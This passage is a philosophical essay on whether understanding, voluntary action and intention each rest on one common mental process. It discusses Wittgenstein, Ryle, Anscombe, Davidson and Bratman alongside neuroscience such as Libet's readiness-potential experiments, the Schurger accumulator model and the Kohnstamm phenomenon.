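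McDowell is right that people can talk of such states without making a mistake. A man who remembers that he understood the series at ten o'clock is remembering something about himself. But described this way, the state of understanding the series is just whatever state B is in when he understands it, which doesn't help us tell whether the boy with his sister's homework is in it too. Marie McGinn, who is broadly sympathetic to McDowell, asks whether his view of rules brings back a form of platonism, on which the correct steps are already there before anyone takes them. McDowell answers that the objection depends on our owing an account of what understanding consists in, and he denies that we owe one. That may be a reasonable place for a philosopher to stop, but it doesn't count against the common-mechanism view, since a scientist can look for such an account whether or not philosophy owes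 one.

### Understanding as a grasp of how things hang together

Other philosophers start from people who understand a subject, or understand why something happened. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), says that one can know many unconnected facts, but to understand a subject one must grasp how they fit together. His main example is a reader who has learnt from an accurate book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America until the late nineteenth century. Kvanvig thinks she understands this even if the book was accurate only by luck, although she would then not *know* it. Stephen Grimm argues in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006) that such luck prevents understanding too. In later work he says that what we grasp is a relation of dependence, which lets us see how changing one thing would change another.

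In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes what people must be able to do to understand why something is so. They must be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They must also be able to work out the conclusion from the reason and the reason from the conclusion, and to do both in similar new cases. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, so this account of grasping is fairly close to the ability view.

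B may know the formula n² + n − 1, use it faultlessly, and still be surprised to hear that no even number will ever appear. Someone with a better grasp sees that n² + n is the same as n(n + 1), which is always even because one of two neighbouring numbers is even, so subtracting 1 always gives an odd number. She also sees that each difference is 2 larger than the last because the step from place n to place n + 1 is 2n + 2. Both understand how the series goes on, but only she understands why it has these features. There is hardly any "why" to grasp in 2, 4, 6, 8, yet we readily say that a child understands it. Kvanvig, Grimm and Hills have therefore described an important kind of understanding, but B doesn't need it to say truthfully that he can go on. A defender of the several-concepts view could treat "understanding how" and "understanding why" as two of the concepts.

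People are bad at judging whether they have this kind of understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of this. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 items. They then wrote out, step by step, how a few of the items worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a cylinder lock, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a question that depended on the mechanism, such as how someone could pick the lock.

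The students' ratings probably didn't fall only because they had at first rated how well they could *use* a zip, and later how well they could explain it. Rozenblit and Keil had shown them beforehand what the different ratings meant, using more and less detailed descriptions of a crossbow. The students weren't just generally overconfident either. In other studies, people's ratings of how well they knew the plot of a film or a procedure such as baking biscuits hardly fell when they had to write it out. Rozenblit and Keil suggest several reasons for the difference, including that people can see a device's parts and mistake this for having an explanation in their heads.

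Rebecca Lawson found something similar with bicycles in 2006. Many people, including some cyclists, thought that the chain went round both wheels.

### Shallow and deep understanding in the brain

The sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) use it as one of their examples to introduce a division of understanding into two grades. Their opinion paper draws on many brain-imaging studies and makes a fairly definite proposal about what happens when people understand language.

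Casto and colleagues begin with the brain's "core language system", a group of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when people listen, read or speak, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. The system recognises words, works out how they combine, and forms a representation of the sentence's meaning that stays similar when the sentence is paraphrased or translated. They call this shallow understanding because they think it reflects only how people use words. They report that the regions respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. People with severe damage to the system can also keep their knowledge of the world.

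On this proposal, deep understanding means building a mental model of the people, objects and places that the words describe. The language system can't do this alone, so it has to pass information to other parts of the brain, a process Casto and colleagues call "exportation". They consider several destinations, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the regions people use to think about other minds, especially one where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet. This region responds strongly when people read a passage and infer what a character believes, but not when a logically similar passage requires an inference about a physical representation. It responds even when they only have to read the passage, and also when they watch silent films about what characters are thinking. The evidence is thinner for physical reasoning. Regions involved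 in it respond more to verbal problems about physical situations than to problems about social ones. The evidence Casto and colleagues have for places is only preliminary.

The results on movement and vision are more disputed. A well-known 2004 experiment found that reading words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated brain areas in or next to those that control the mouth, arm and leg. But many such studies averaged results across people whose brain regions lie in slightly different places. Researchers also still disagree about when this activation occurs and whether people need it to understand the words. Casto and colleagues also cite a study in which people understood descriptions of motion without activating the brain regions for seeing motion.

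It is unclear whether this proposal describes one process or several. Exportation sounds like a single process, and if it occurred in every case of deep understanding, defenders of the common-mechanism view could claim it as the mechanism. But understanding that a character is jealous would then involve thinking about minds, while understanding how to get to the station would involve a map of the town. In both cases, information goes from the language system to whichever system suits the subject. Different processes share this pattern, much as different processes in reading aloud shared a dependence on the page. Even the pattern isn't settled, since Casto and colleagues leave open whether the language system selects the right destination or sends everything to all the other regions, which then use what they can.

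There could still be one final stage. Many psychologists think that we combine everything a text describes into a single "situation model", and some brain studies seemed to locate this in one large network. More recent work has found that this is actually two separate networks, one for thinking about minds and the other apparently for places. Casto and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether several systems produce the situation model together, rather than one region alone.

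The word "requires" also needs care, because Casto and colleagues *define* deep understanding as building rich mental models, which may draw on memories, general knowledge and the senses. If the language system can't build such models, it follows almost immediately that deep understanding involves other regions. It remains open which regions these are and how often people build such models. Casto and colleagues think shallow understanding may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist, and that a patient will probably process a doctor's account of a treatment more deeply after the diagnosis than before it. In ordinary English, we would say the listener understood the receptionist too, even if we learned that he built no model of what she said.

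The proposal does not cover B, since he was looking at numbers and his "Now I can go on" need not have begun with language. Even for language, Casto and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed behavioural test of how deeply people have understood something, and would need one to find out whether the hypothesis is false. A scan may show that the regions for thinking about minds were active while a woman read a story, but she could have been trying and failing to work out what the characters believed. Someone would have to ask her about the story to find out whether she understood it.

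## Deliberate and voluntary action

An old explanation of voluntary action, which fits the single-process view, is that an act of will, or volition, causes it. Many philosophers have said that when a man raises his arm, he performs such an act and it makes the arm go up, but that no such act occurs when his arm jerks up in his sleep. Late in the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein treats the question of what makes an action voluntary as the same problem he had already met with reading and thinking.

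### From the heavy weight to the arm at the wall

Wittgenstein's first example is a man who deliberates whether to lift a fairly heavy weight, decides to do it, and lifts it with some effort. He calls this a "full-fledged case" of willing, but adds that he chose the expression because it is misleading. The deliberation, decision and effort distinguish the man's action from a case in which his hand and the weight merely go up. So we take our ideas about the will from examples like this one, and then assume that every voluntary action must contain the same things in a less obvious form.

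A man who has just lit his own cigarette may see that his neighbour wants a light and hand him the burning match without deliberation or effort. A woman writing a letter moves her hand voluntarily, but she doesn't decide on each stroke of the pen. Her hand might get tired, but that isn't the feeling of pulling or pushing that goes with lifting a weight. Wittgenstein compares lifting a weight with raising an arm to point at something overhead, and then with raising one's eyes to look at it. We can hardly imagine what the effort of raising one's eyes would be, which counts against the reply that the woman makes an effort too slight to notice.

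In the next example, a man in bed asks himself whether it is time to get up, tries to make up his mind, and suddenly finds himself getting up. The example probably comes from William James, who described getting up on a freezing morning in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The man deliberated, but no decision followed. Even so, it sounds wrong to say that he *found* himself getting up, as if he were watching somebody else.

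Wittgenstein describes a case in which you can properly say that you find your arm rising. If you stand sideways to a wall with your arm hanging down, press the back of your hand hard against the wall while keeping the arm stiff, then step away and let the arm hang loose, it begins to rise without your doing anything. A man getting out of bed, by contrast, isn't surprised by what his body does and doesn't watch to see what it will do next.

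Wittgenstein concludes that there is "not one common difference" between voluntary and involuntary acts, namely the presence or absence of an act of volition. His conclusion allows that every voluntary act may differ from every involuntary one in some way, as long as it is not the same way in every case. Lifting the weight differs from the arm rising by itself because it takes effort, while getting out of bed differs from the arm rising because it involves no surprise.

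We can observe our voluntary acts as we would observe an arm that rises involuntarily. In Wittgenstein's example, you draw a square with its diagonals while looking only at a mirror that stands on the paper. You watch your hand with curiosity, and it often goes the wrong way, but you are still moving it voluntarily. Involuntary acts vary too. A cry of "Help!" may surprise the person who utters it, a man whose arm a stronger man forces up struggles the whole time, and someone who talks in his sleep doesn't know that he is talking.

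These examples are strong evidence against the view that every voluntary act has a conscious ingredient. They are weaker evidence against the view that all voluntary acts have a common relation to their circumstances, and Wittgenstein himself says that circumstances often make an act voluntary. For instance, people can usually stop a voluntary action if someone asks them to. This ability isn't an ingredient of the action in the way that effort is, so his examples don't rule out that it distinguishes voluntary acts from involuntary ones.

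### Subtracting the arm's movement

In section 621 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks his best-known question about the will. Whenever I raise my arm, my arm goes up, and he asks what remains of the first fact once we take away the second. The obvious answer is an act of will, but the surrounding sections, from 611 to 628, make it less attractive. Candlish complains in *Das Wollen ist auch nur eine Erfahrung* that philosophers usually take the question out of context.

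Wittgenstein points out that we don't wait for an arm to go up, as we might wait for our heart to stop thumping, so he resists the temptation to say that willing is merely an experience that comes when it comes. He adds that we use no instrument to raise the arm, not even a wish. In section 615, he considers the suggestion that willing, if it isn't a kind of wishing, must be the action itself. In that case willing includes speaking, writing and lifting something, as well as trying to do these things, and is as varied as these activities.

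Another of Wittgenstein's examples is a trick with crossed hands. If you interlock your fingers in a certain way, you may be unable to move a finger that someone points to until that person touches it. We want to say that before the touch you couldn't even *will* to move it. In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein warns against explaining this by saying that the touch tells you which finger to move. That would suggest that we normally move a finger by knowing how to bring the movement about, as if we first had to choose the right muscle.

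In section 627, a man decides to pull a bell at five o'clock. When the clock strikes, he would normally say that he raises his arm, not that his arm makes a certain movement. Wittgenstein then says that one might call the absence of surprise the mark of voluntary movement. This comes close to naming a common difference after all, but it needs some qualification, because a person drawing while looking in a mirror is often surprised by where the pencil goes.

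*Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* argues that Wittgenstein rejects the question in section 621 and isn't asking for a theory that neuroscientists might supply. We may still answer "I willed it" to indicate that the movement was voluntary. A comparison with contracts supports this interpretation. If we subtract the fact that a woman wrote her name from the fact that she signed a contract, what remains is such things as the wording of the document and the law, not a second, inner signature. But raising an arm may not be like signing a contract, and what remains could still be something in the person.

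### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea of acts of will, or volitions, more directly in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He pointed out that people never report performing them, and can't say how many they performed before lunch or whether they were difficult.

Ryle's regress argument starts from the definition of a voluntary act as one that a volition causes. He asks whether the volition is itself voluntary. If it is, another volition must have caused it, and another must have caused that one, without end, so nobody could ever begin to act. If it isn't, a man who pulls a trigger does so because of something he couldn't help, and it is hard to see why pulling the trigger should count as voluntary.

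The argument works against anyone who applies the definition to everything a person does, including volitions. A defender can instead apply it only to bodily movements and say that volitions are voluntary by nature, much as we don't need a second lamp to see the lamp that lights a room. Hugh McCann later defended volitions in roughly this way. But this defender explains why movements are voluntary only by appealing to volitions, and can't explain why volitions are voluntary. A critic may also ask why, if a volition can be voluntary without an earlier volition, handing someone a match can't be voluntary without one.

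### Ideas of movement, and trying

James explained voluntary action by a single process that in most cases requires no special act of will. An infant's limbs first move by reflex or at random, and the infant learns what each movement feels like and what it brings about. Later, James thought, the idea of these effects is enough to produce the movement, unless another idea opposes it. When a man lies in bed in a freezing room, for example, the thought of the cold holds back the idea of getting up. When his attention drifts to the day ahead, nothing opposes the idea of getting up, and he does. In harder cases, James thought, we also make an effort of will, which consists of keeping our attention on the difficult idea.

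The theory applies equally to the match and the weight, and it has some experimental support. In 2001 Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel had people press keys that produced different tones. Afterwards, hearing a tone made people more likely to choose the key that had produced it.

Wittgenstein thinks it would be absurd to say that drawing while looking in a mirror is voluntary because we first picture a feeling in our muscles and decide to bring it about. James can answer that nobody has to *decide* to bring the feeling about, since the idea of it is enough. But his theory requires the idea to occur every time, and a woman writing quickly doesn't notice an idea of each stroke. If her ideas are unconscious, the theory may still be true, but it becomes a hypothesis about a mechanism that introspection can't support.

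Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby developed another single-process theory in the 1970s and 1980s, on which every intentional action involves an event of trying. Suppose a woman is about to pick up a suitcase, and an onlooker wrongly believes it is nailed to the floor. He says that she will try to lift it, and she lifts it easily. What he said was true, and she would have done the same if nobody had been watching, so people seem to try even when an action is easy. Wittgenstein denies this in section 622, saying that when he raises his arm he doesn't usually *try* to raise it. Defenders of trying reply that it would be odd to say that he tries, because this suggests difficulty, but that the remark can still be true.

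James also described a patient who had lost all feeling in his arm. If someone held the arm down and told him to close his eyes and raise it, he was astonished to find, when he opened his eyes, that it hadn't moved. Something does seem to be left here when we subtract the movement, because the man tried to raise his arm.

The examples of the suitcase and the patient give us good reason to think that we can truly say "he tried" of anyone who acts intentionally, but they don't show that the same kind of event occurs each time. One person tries to lift a suitcase by pulling on it, and another tries to remember a name by going through the alphabet. Hornsby identifies the trying with the action, which she says causes the body's movement, so on her theory trying isn't a separate event that comes before the action.

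### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage on the scalp that can begin a second or more before people move at a time they choose themselves. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the start of this build-up with the moment people felt the urge to move. Five students watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. After the first turn, they flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers averaged the recordings over series of 40 movements.

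When the students said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the build-up began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, which came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. In series where they had planned some of the movements, the build-up began about 800 milliseconds before the urge. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

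If so, the conscious urge isn't the act of will that starts the movement. A defender of the common-mechanism view could reply that the readiness potential reveals the real act of will, which is unconscious. But the experiment can't establish whether one process is behind voluntary actions, because the students all made the same small movement for no particular reason.

The instructions also made the movement unusual. The students had to let the urge appear "on its own", and some said they were "watching for" it. This is close to the observing attitude that Wittgenstein thought we lack when we get out of bed. In three of the series, students reported a few movements that surprised them because they had felt no urge beforehand. Libet and colleagues still regarded these movements as voluntary. If they were right, neither a conscious urge nor the absence of surprise is necessary for a voluntary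 act.

*The performance of mind* makes a different objection, that the students had consciously decided to move before the build-up began and only the exact moment remained open. They were like the man who has decided to pull the bell at five, except that they had no clock to signal when to move.

Psychologists who study such movements have a different full-fledged case of voluntary action, almost the opposite of the man with the weight. *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* reports that researchers often describe voluntary actions as those people start themselves, without an immediate external incentive such as a reward or a threat. This description fits the flexed wrist but fits the man with the match less well, since he acts because he sees what his neighbour wants.

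### Noise that crosses a threshold

Most researchers took the readiness potential to be the brain's preparation for the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of it comes from averaging random fluctuations. In their model, activity in the motor system drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Over each short time Δt, the activity x changes as follows:

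change in x = (I − kx)Δt + noise

I is a constant input that comes from knowing one has to move at some point, and kx is a leak that grows with x. Without the noise, x would settle at I/k. This level is below the threshold, so the movement starts only when the noise happens to carry x that high.

Researchers who study the readiness potential look only at stretches of brain activity that end in a movement. Activity has usually been rising just before it crosses the threshold for movement, so the average of these stretches shows a smooth build-up. Similarly, if a river's level varied at random, its average over the hours before each flood would show a steady rise, although nothing had been preparing the flood.

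Schurger and colleagues gave 16 people Libet's task and chose the model's settings to match how long they waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the average readiness potential of the 14 people who clearly showed one (r² = 0.96). In a second experiment, people sometimes heard a click and had to press the button immediately. According to the model, people should react faster when the activity happens to be near the threshold already. As predicted, the fastest third of responses followed a build-up that had started before the click, though participants could not have known when the click would come.

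On this account, the brain commits to the movement only about 150 milliseconds beforehand, roughly when people say they feel the urge to move. The long interval between an unconscious decision and a conscious one would then disappear. *Probing for intentions* gives some support to this account. Researchers interrupted people to ask whether they were aware of preparing to move, and the build-ups in brain activity before these interruptions were unrelated to what people reported.

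However, Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that the readiness potential *could* reflect such fluctuations. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes still consider the evidence indirect (*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, 2023). Some evidence also points to more consistent preparation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people waiting for a target skip ahead when they chose, and compared this with skipping on instruction. People's brain activity became more similar across trials before the skips they chose themselves. The model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that noise decreases before such actions.

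The model offers some support for a single mechanism, because Schurger and colleagues think we decide when to move in the same way whether we have evidence to go on or only noise. But this mechanism need not be in one place, since the imaging study *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* found build-ups of activity in sensory, association and motor areas. Crossing the threshold is also not much like an act of will, because in the model a click can also trigger it.

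### Choices with consequences

People usually have reasons for the voluntary actions that matter to them. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared arbitrary choices with consequential ones. It analysed recordings from 18 people who saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, they were choosing which charity would receive a $1,000 donation. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key they pressed. They had to press as soon as they had decided.

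People took 2.33 seconds on average over the consequential choices and 0.99 seconds over the arbitrary ones. They chose the charity they had rated more highly beforehand in 91 per cent of the consequential choices and in 52 per cent of the arbitrary ones, which is close to chance.

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices and no reliable one before consequential choices. When analysed individually, fourteen people showed a significant build-up before arbitrary choices, but five showed one before consequential choices. One statistical test was inconclusive, and the researchers allow that the potential may have been greatly reduced rather than absent. The longer decision times for consequential choices are very unlikely to explain the difference, because it remained when the researchers compared each person's faster consequential choices with their slower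 arbitrary ones.

Maoz and colleagues suggest that a person's values drive consequential choices, while random fluctuations drive arbitrary ones. Their model, which includes both mechanisms, reproduced the results, though they don't claim it is the only model that could. Of the experiments on the readiness potential, theirs gives the best evidence for several processes. It also makes the readiness potential a poor candidate for the act of will, since the choices for which people had the clearest reasons seemed to lack it.

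A later signal, which shows the brain preparing one hand and not the other, was the same in both kinds of choice. A defender of the single-process view might therefore look for the act of will in these last commands to the muscles. An involuntary movement that uses the same commands would test this idea, and the movement of Wittgenstein's arm at the wall may be one.

### The arm that rises by itself

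Physiologists call this effect the Kohnstamm phenomenon, after a German doctor who described it about a century ago. *Experimental investigations of control principles of involuntary movement* (De Havas, Gomi and Haggard, 2017) reviews the research on it. People usually push outwards for about 30 seconds and then relax. The muscle is inactive for one to three seconds, and then the arm begins to rise, often until it is horizontal. The effect typically lasts 10 to 60 seconds, and about three quarters of healthy people show it. Many say that the arm feels light or moves by itself.

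Wittgenstein said that this movement involves no muscular strain at all. That describes how it feels, but recordings from the shoulder show that the muscle is active while the arm rises, much as in a voluntary movement. De Havas and colleagues describe the two movements as physically indistinguishable, though they feel entirely different.

Later experiments found both similarities and differences between the involuntary movement and a voluntary one. *Sensorimotor organization of a sustained involuntary movement* reports that when an obstacle blocked the rising arm, the muscle's immediate response was about as large as in a voluntary movement, but people overestimated the force their arm was exerting. In *Low Gain Servo Control During the Kohnstamm Phenomenon*, De Havas, Ito and colleagues (2018) applied a small force to help or resist the moving arm. They concluded that automatic corrections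 are weaker in the involuntary movement, so the two movements may not be physically identical.

De Havas and colleagues think that the commands for the involuntary movement reach the muscles by the same pathways as voluntary ones. If so, those commands can't be the act of will. They propose that the involuntary movement lacks an efference copy, a copy of the command that the brain uses to predict and cancel the sensations a movement will cause. Without it, the arm's movement feels as if it came from outside.

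The efference copy is a better candidate for the common difference than the readiness potential, because it would explain why our own movements don't surprise us. But the evidence that it is missing here is indirect, and an efference copy doesn't seem to be enough to make a movement voluntary. The brain probably also uses these copies to stop the world from seeming to jump when we move our eyes, which we do several times a second without noticing. And a man can voluntarily keep silent when asked a question, without sending his muscles any command for the brain to copy.

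Being able to stop a movement doesn't distinguish voluntary acts from involuntary ones either. In an early study of seven people that De Havas and colleagues include, participants could stop their arm from rising involuntarily without using the opposing muscle, especially at the start. But they couldn't start the movement on request. They could only bring it on indirectly, by first pushing against something. Being able to start on request therefore distinguishes raising an arm from this involuntary rise, but it doesn't distinguish a voluntary cry of "Help!" from an involuntary one, because the person who cried out involuntarily could also have done it on request.

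### What, when and whether

In 2008 Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard divided intentional action into three decisions: what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it. Libet's students already knew what they were going to do and had agreed to do it, so they decided only when. The people choosing between charities decided mainly what to do, in this case which key to press.

The decision whether to act is harder to study, because a person who decides against acting usually does nothing a researcher can record. In 2007, Brass and Haggard asked people to prepare a key press each time but to cancel some of them at the last moment, as they chose. Part of the frontal cortex near the midline was more active when people cancelled the movement than when they went ahead. In *There Is No Free Won't* (2013), Filevich, Kühn and Haggard let 13 people choose between pressing a key quickly and holding back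 briefly. Brain activity just before the signal to respond predicted which they would choose. Libet had suggested that people could consciously veto a movement the brain had begun unconsciously, but this evidence suggests that the veto also has earlier causes in the brain.

Brass and Haggard had few studies to rely on when they proposed their division. In 2017, Laura Zapparoli and her colleagues combined more imaging studies and also found partly separate brain regions for the three decisions. This suggests several processes, though a defender of the single-process view could call them stages of one process.

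But if the three decisions are stages of one process that makes an act voluntary, each should occur in every voluntary act. The *Brown Book* examples suggest otherwise. The man with the weight decides whether to lift it. The man in bed knows he has to get up and has trouble only deciding when. The man with the match sees an unlit cigarette and holds out his hand. There is no sign that he makes any of the three decisions, unless we assume he must have because he acted voluntarily.

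## Intention in people

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with three uses of the concept: people express an intention for the future, act with a further intention, and do things intentionally. A man who has trouble getting out of bed may have gone to sleep intending to be up by seven, and when he finally gets up, he may do so in order to catch a train. He also gets up intentionally, whereas someone who rolls out of bed asleep does not. McGinn argues in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention* that Wittgenstein was already working out most of the basic elements of this account while Anscombe, who later translated his *Philosophical Investigations*, was his pupil.

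### Why Anscombe won't call the word ambiguous

Intending to do something, doing it intentionally, and doing it for a further purpose don't always occur together. A man may intend to get up at seven but sleep through his alarm. A woman may hum intentionally while she works without humming for any further purpose. An account of intention based only on plans for the future, or only on purposes, would wrongly exclude her humming.

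Anscombe finds it implausible that "intention" has several senses. In a passage that Holton quotes in *Anscombe I*, she says that when we talk of different senses of a word that clearly isn't equivocal, we are probably "pretty much in the dark" about the concept. The connections between the word's uses support her view. A woman says on Monday that she is going to dig up the lawn to plant potatoes. On Tuesday she is digging it up for the same reason, and obviously doing so intentionally. It would be a strange coincidence if the word had a different meaning on each day.

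But if the word isn't ambiguous, there must be a reason it covers all three uses. The single-process view has a simple explanation, that the same mental state is present each time, before the action on Monday and during it on Tuesday. *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* points out that philosophers usually describe her first use as *having* an intention, whereas she wrote about *expressing* one, as when someone says "I'm going for a walk". The difference matters because a philosopher who starts with having an intention has already assumed a mental state and will naturally look for it in the other uses.

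### Intending to mate

Wittgenstein gives an example near the end of his discussion of meaning and believing in the *Brown Book*. A chess player makes a move, someone asks whether he intended to mate his opponent, and he says that he did. The questioner then asks how he could know this, since all he knew was what happened within him when he moved. Wittgenstein suggests the player might answer, "Under these circumstances this was intending to mate him."

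Wittgenstein compares intention with checkmate. A child who puts a few chessmen on a board and goes through the motions of taking a king has not checkmated anyone. No thought the child might have would turn those motions into checkmate, because checkmate requires a game with rules, two sides and a position. In section 337 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that intention, too, is embedded in "human customs and institutions". If nobody had invented chess, I could not intend to play it, whatever pictures of knights and bishops went through my mind.

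The chess comparison only partly succeeds. The rules and the position determine whether a move is checkmate, but not whether the player intended it. Two players might make the same mating move from the same position, one because she has seen the mate and the other because he wants to protect his queen. Since their games are alike, the difference must have something to do with the players, though it need not be an event at the moment of moving. She would be astonished if the king escaped, could have said beforehand why it wouldn't, and has perhaps been preparing the mate for five moves. But these facts are also circumstances, so Wittgenstein can include them in his account.

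Some intentions do not require an institution. Wittgenstein's example of the natural expression of an intention is a cat stalking a bird. The cat has no customs in the relevant sense, but its surroundings still matter, because the same crouch in front of a food bowl would not be stalking.

### Remembering what one was going to do

Sections 631 to 660 of the *Investigations* are mostly about intentions that people report afterwards. Someone interrupts you, and a few minutes later you can still say what you were going to say. You remember some details of the moment, such as having opened your mouth, but even together they don't show how your sentence would have continued. Wittgenstein compares them to a snapshot in which only a hand, part of a face and a hat are visible. Yet you seem to know what the whole picture shows. He thinks you simply remember what you were going to say, rather than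 working it out from the details.

Wittgenstein says that if you try to remember an inner experience of intending precisely, it seems to vanish, and you find thoughts, feelings, movements and connections with earlier situations instead. Even if a particular tickle accompanied every one of your intentions, you would have no right to call the tickle the intention. Words would not be enough either, because a man who was briefly tempted to deceive a friend might have said to himself "Now I'll deceive him" without meaning it seriously. If he is later ashamed of his intention, the whole history of the incident justifies his shame.

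The passage begins with a man who says that he is going to take two powders and that in half an hour he will be sick. Both remarks are about the future and either may turn out false, but only the second is a forecast based on evidence. Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, he has made his mistake in the shop and can't correct it by crossing out "butter". But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and he can correct it by crossing out the word.

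Wittgenstein relates "I was then going to say" to "I could then have gone on", which someone might say after understanding a series. As with understanding, his examples of intention don't rule out a lasting state, and such a state might explain why a speaker who is interrupted can finish his sentence confidently.

### Reasons that cause

The American philosopher Donald Davidson tried to explain intention using only beliefs and desires. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he said that a person's reason for acting consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do them or feeling obliged to, and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping it will do so.

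The woman may also have a reason for flipping the switch that she doesn't act on. Suppose she wants to show a guest that the new bulb works and knows that flipping the switch will show him, but this desire plays no part in why she flips it now. Davidson argued that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to flip the switch. In this theory, she acts "with the intention of" lighting the room if her desire to light it and her belief that the switch will do so cause her action. She doesn't need a further state called an intention.

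The theory best fits acting with a further intention, because there we have an action and a purpose and need only connect them. It fits intending for the future poorly. Davidson later gave the example of a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never gets round to it. He may never buy a plank, in which case his desire and belief have caused no action.

It is also hard to say *how* reasons must cause an action for it to be intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Anscombe had already described a man who trembles because someone says "Tremble!" in a terrible voice, but who is not obeying an order. Davidson replied that reasons must cause the action "in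 the right way", but, as Kalis (2019) notes in *No Intentions in the Brain*, he eventually concluded that nobody could say what the right way is.

### An all-out judgement

In *Intending* (1978), Davidson accounted for the squirrel house case by accepting that intentions are distinct states. Each desire, he thought, supports only a limited judgement, such as that a sweet is worth eating in so far as it is sweet, or not worth eating in so far as it is bad for the teeth. A person can accept many such judgements without being any nearer to eating the sweet. To act, he needs an "all-out" judgement that eating it is desirable, without any such qualification. Davidson identified intending to do something with an all-out judgement of this kind, made in the light of what the person believes about the future.

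Davidson designed this account for intentions about the future, and it fits that use best. But Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, found a problem even there. Suppose I could stop at either of two bookshops on my way home, but not both, and I find them equally attractive. If intending requires judging that one option is *better*, I can't intend to go to either. If it only requires judging that an option is *at least as good* as the others, I intend to go to both, though I know this is impossible. In practice I pick one, and that settles where I'll go. My judgement of the shops doesn't change when I pick, so the intention must be something other than that judgement.

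Small intentional actions are a bigger problem for the account. The woman who hums at her work would say that she does it for no particular reason, and it is hard to believe that she has made an all-out judgement in favour of humming. Davidson could say that the humming itself is the judgement, since he allows that this may be true of a brief action. But calling her humming a judgement adds little to saying that she hums intentionally.

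### Commitment to a plan

Bratman's own theory, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), begins with what happens after I have picked which of two bookshops to visit. I stop weighing one against the other, and I reopen the question only if something new turns up, such as a notice that the shop has closed. I now have to work out how to get there. My intention also rules out other options, such as agreeing to meet a friend across town at the same hour. When the time comes, I will go unless I have changed my mind. Wanting to go has none of these effects, since I can want to visit both shops all afternoon without having to work out how to get to either.

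Bratman thinks people need states with these roles because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with others and with their future selves. Intentions are commitments to plans, usually partial ones that people fill in as they go. *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* contrasts theories that treat intentions as distinct mental states, as Bratman's does, with reductive theories such as Davidson's (1963).

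His theory must also account for people who doubt themselves. A man may intend to wash the car but, knowing how forgetful he is, not believe that he will. Kalis, following the philosopher Richard Scheer, objects that allowing this cuts the link between intention and commitment. This objection seems too strict. A forgetful man who ties string round his finger is more committed than most people, because he doubts that he will remember.

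Bratman's account is the best of the theories for intending for the future, but he acknowledges that it fits intentional action less well. If you throw me a ball without warning and I catch it, I catch it intentionally, but I had no plan. In another of his examples, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. He hits the first target, as he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. But if he *intended* to hit the first, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he treated them alike. He would then have intended two things he knew he couldn't do together, which would be irrational, yet trying for both was not irrational. Bratman concludes that someone can do a thing intentionally without having intended to do that thing. He still requires that the person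 intended *something*, such as trying to hit the target. Intending to do something and doing it intentionally therefore remain connected, but no longer because both involve one state with the same content.

### The question "Why?"

According to Anscombe, what intentional actions have in common is that a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to them. In this sense, "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting, not for evidence or a mere cause. If you ask me why I knocked a cup off the table and I say that something startled me, I have given you a cause. The question doesn't apply if I say that I didn't know I was doing it, or that the movement was involuntary. It does apply if I answer "For no particular reason", just as the question of how much money I have in my pocket applies when the answer is "None". Humming for no particular reason can therefore be intentional.

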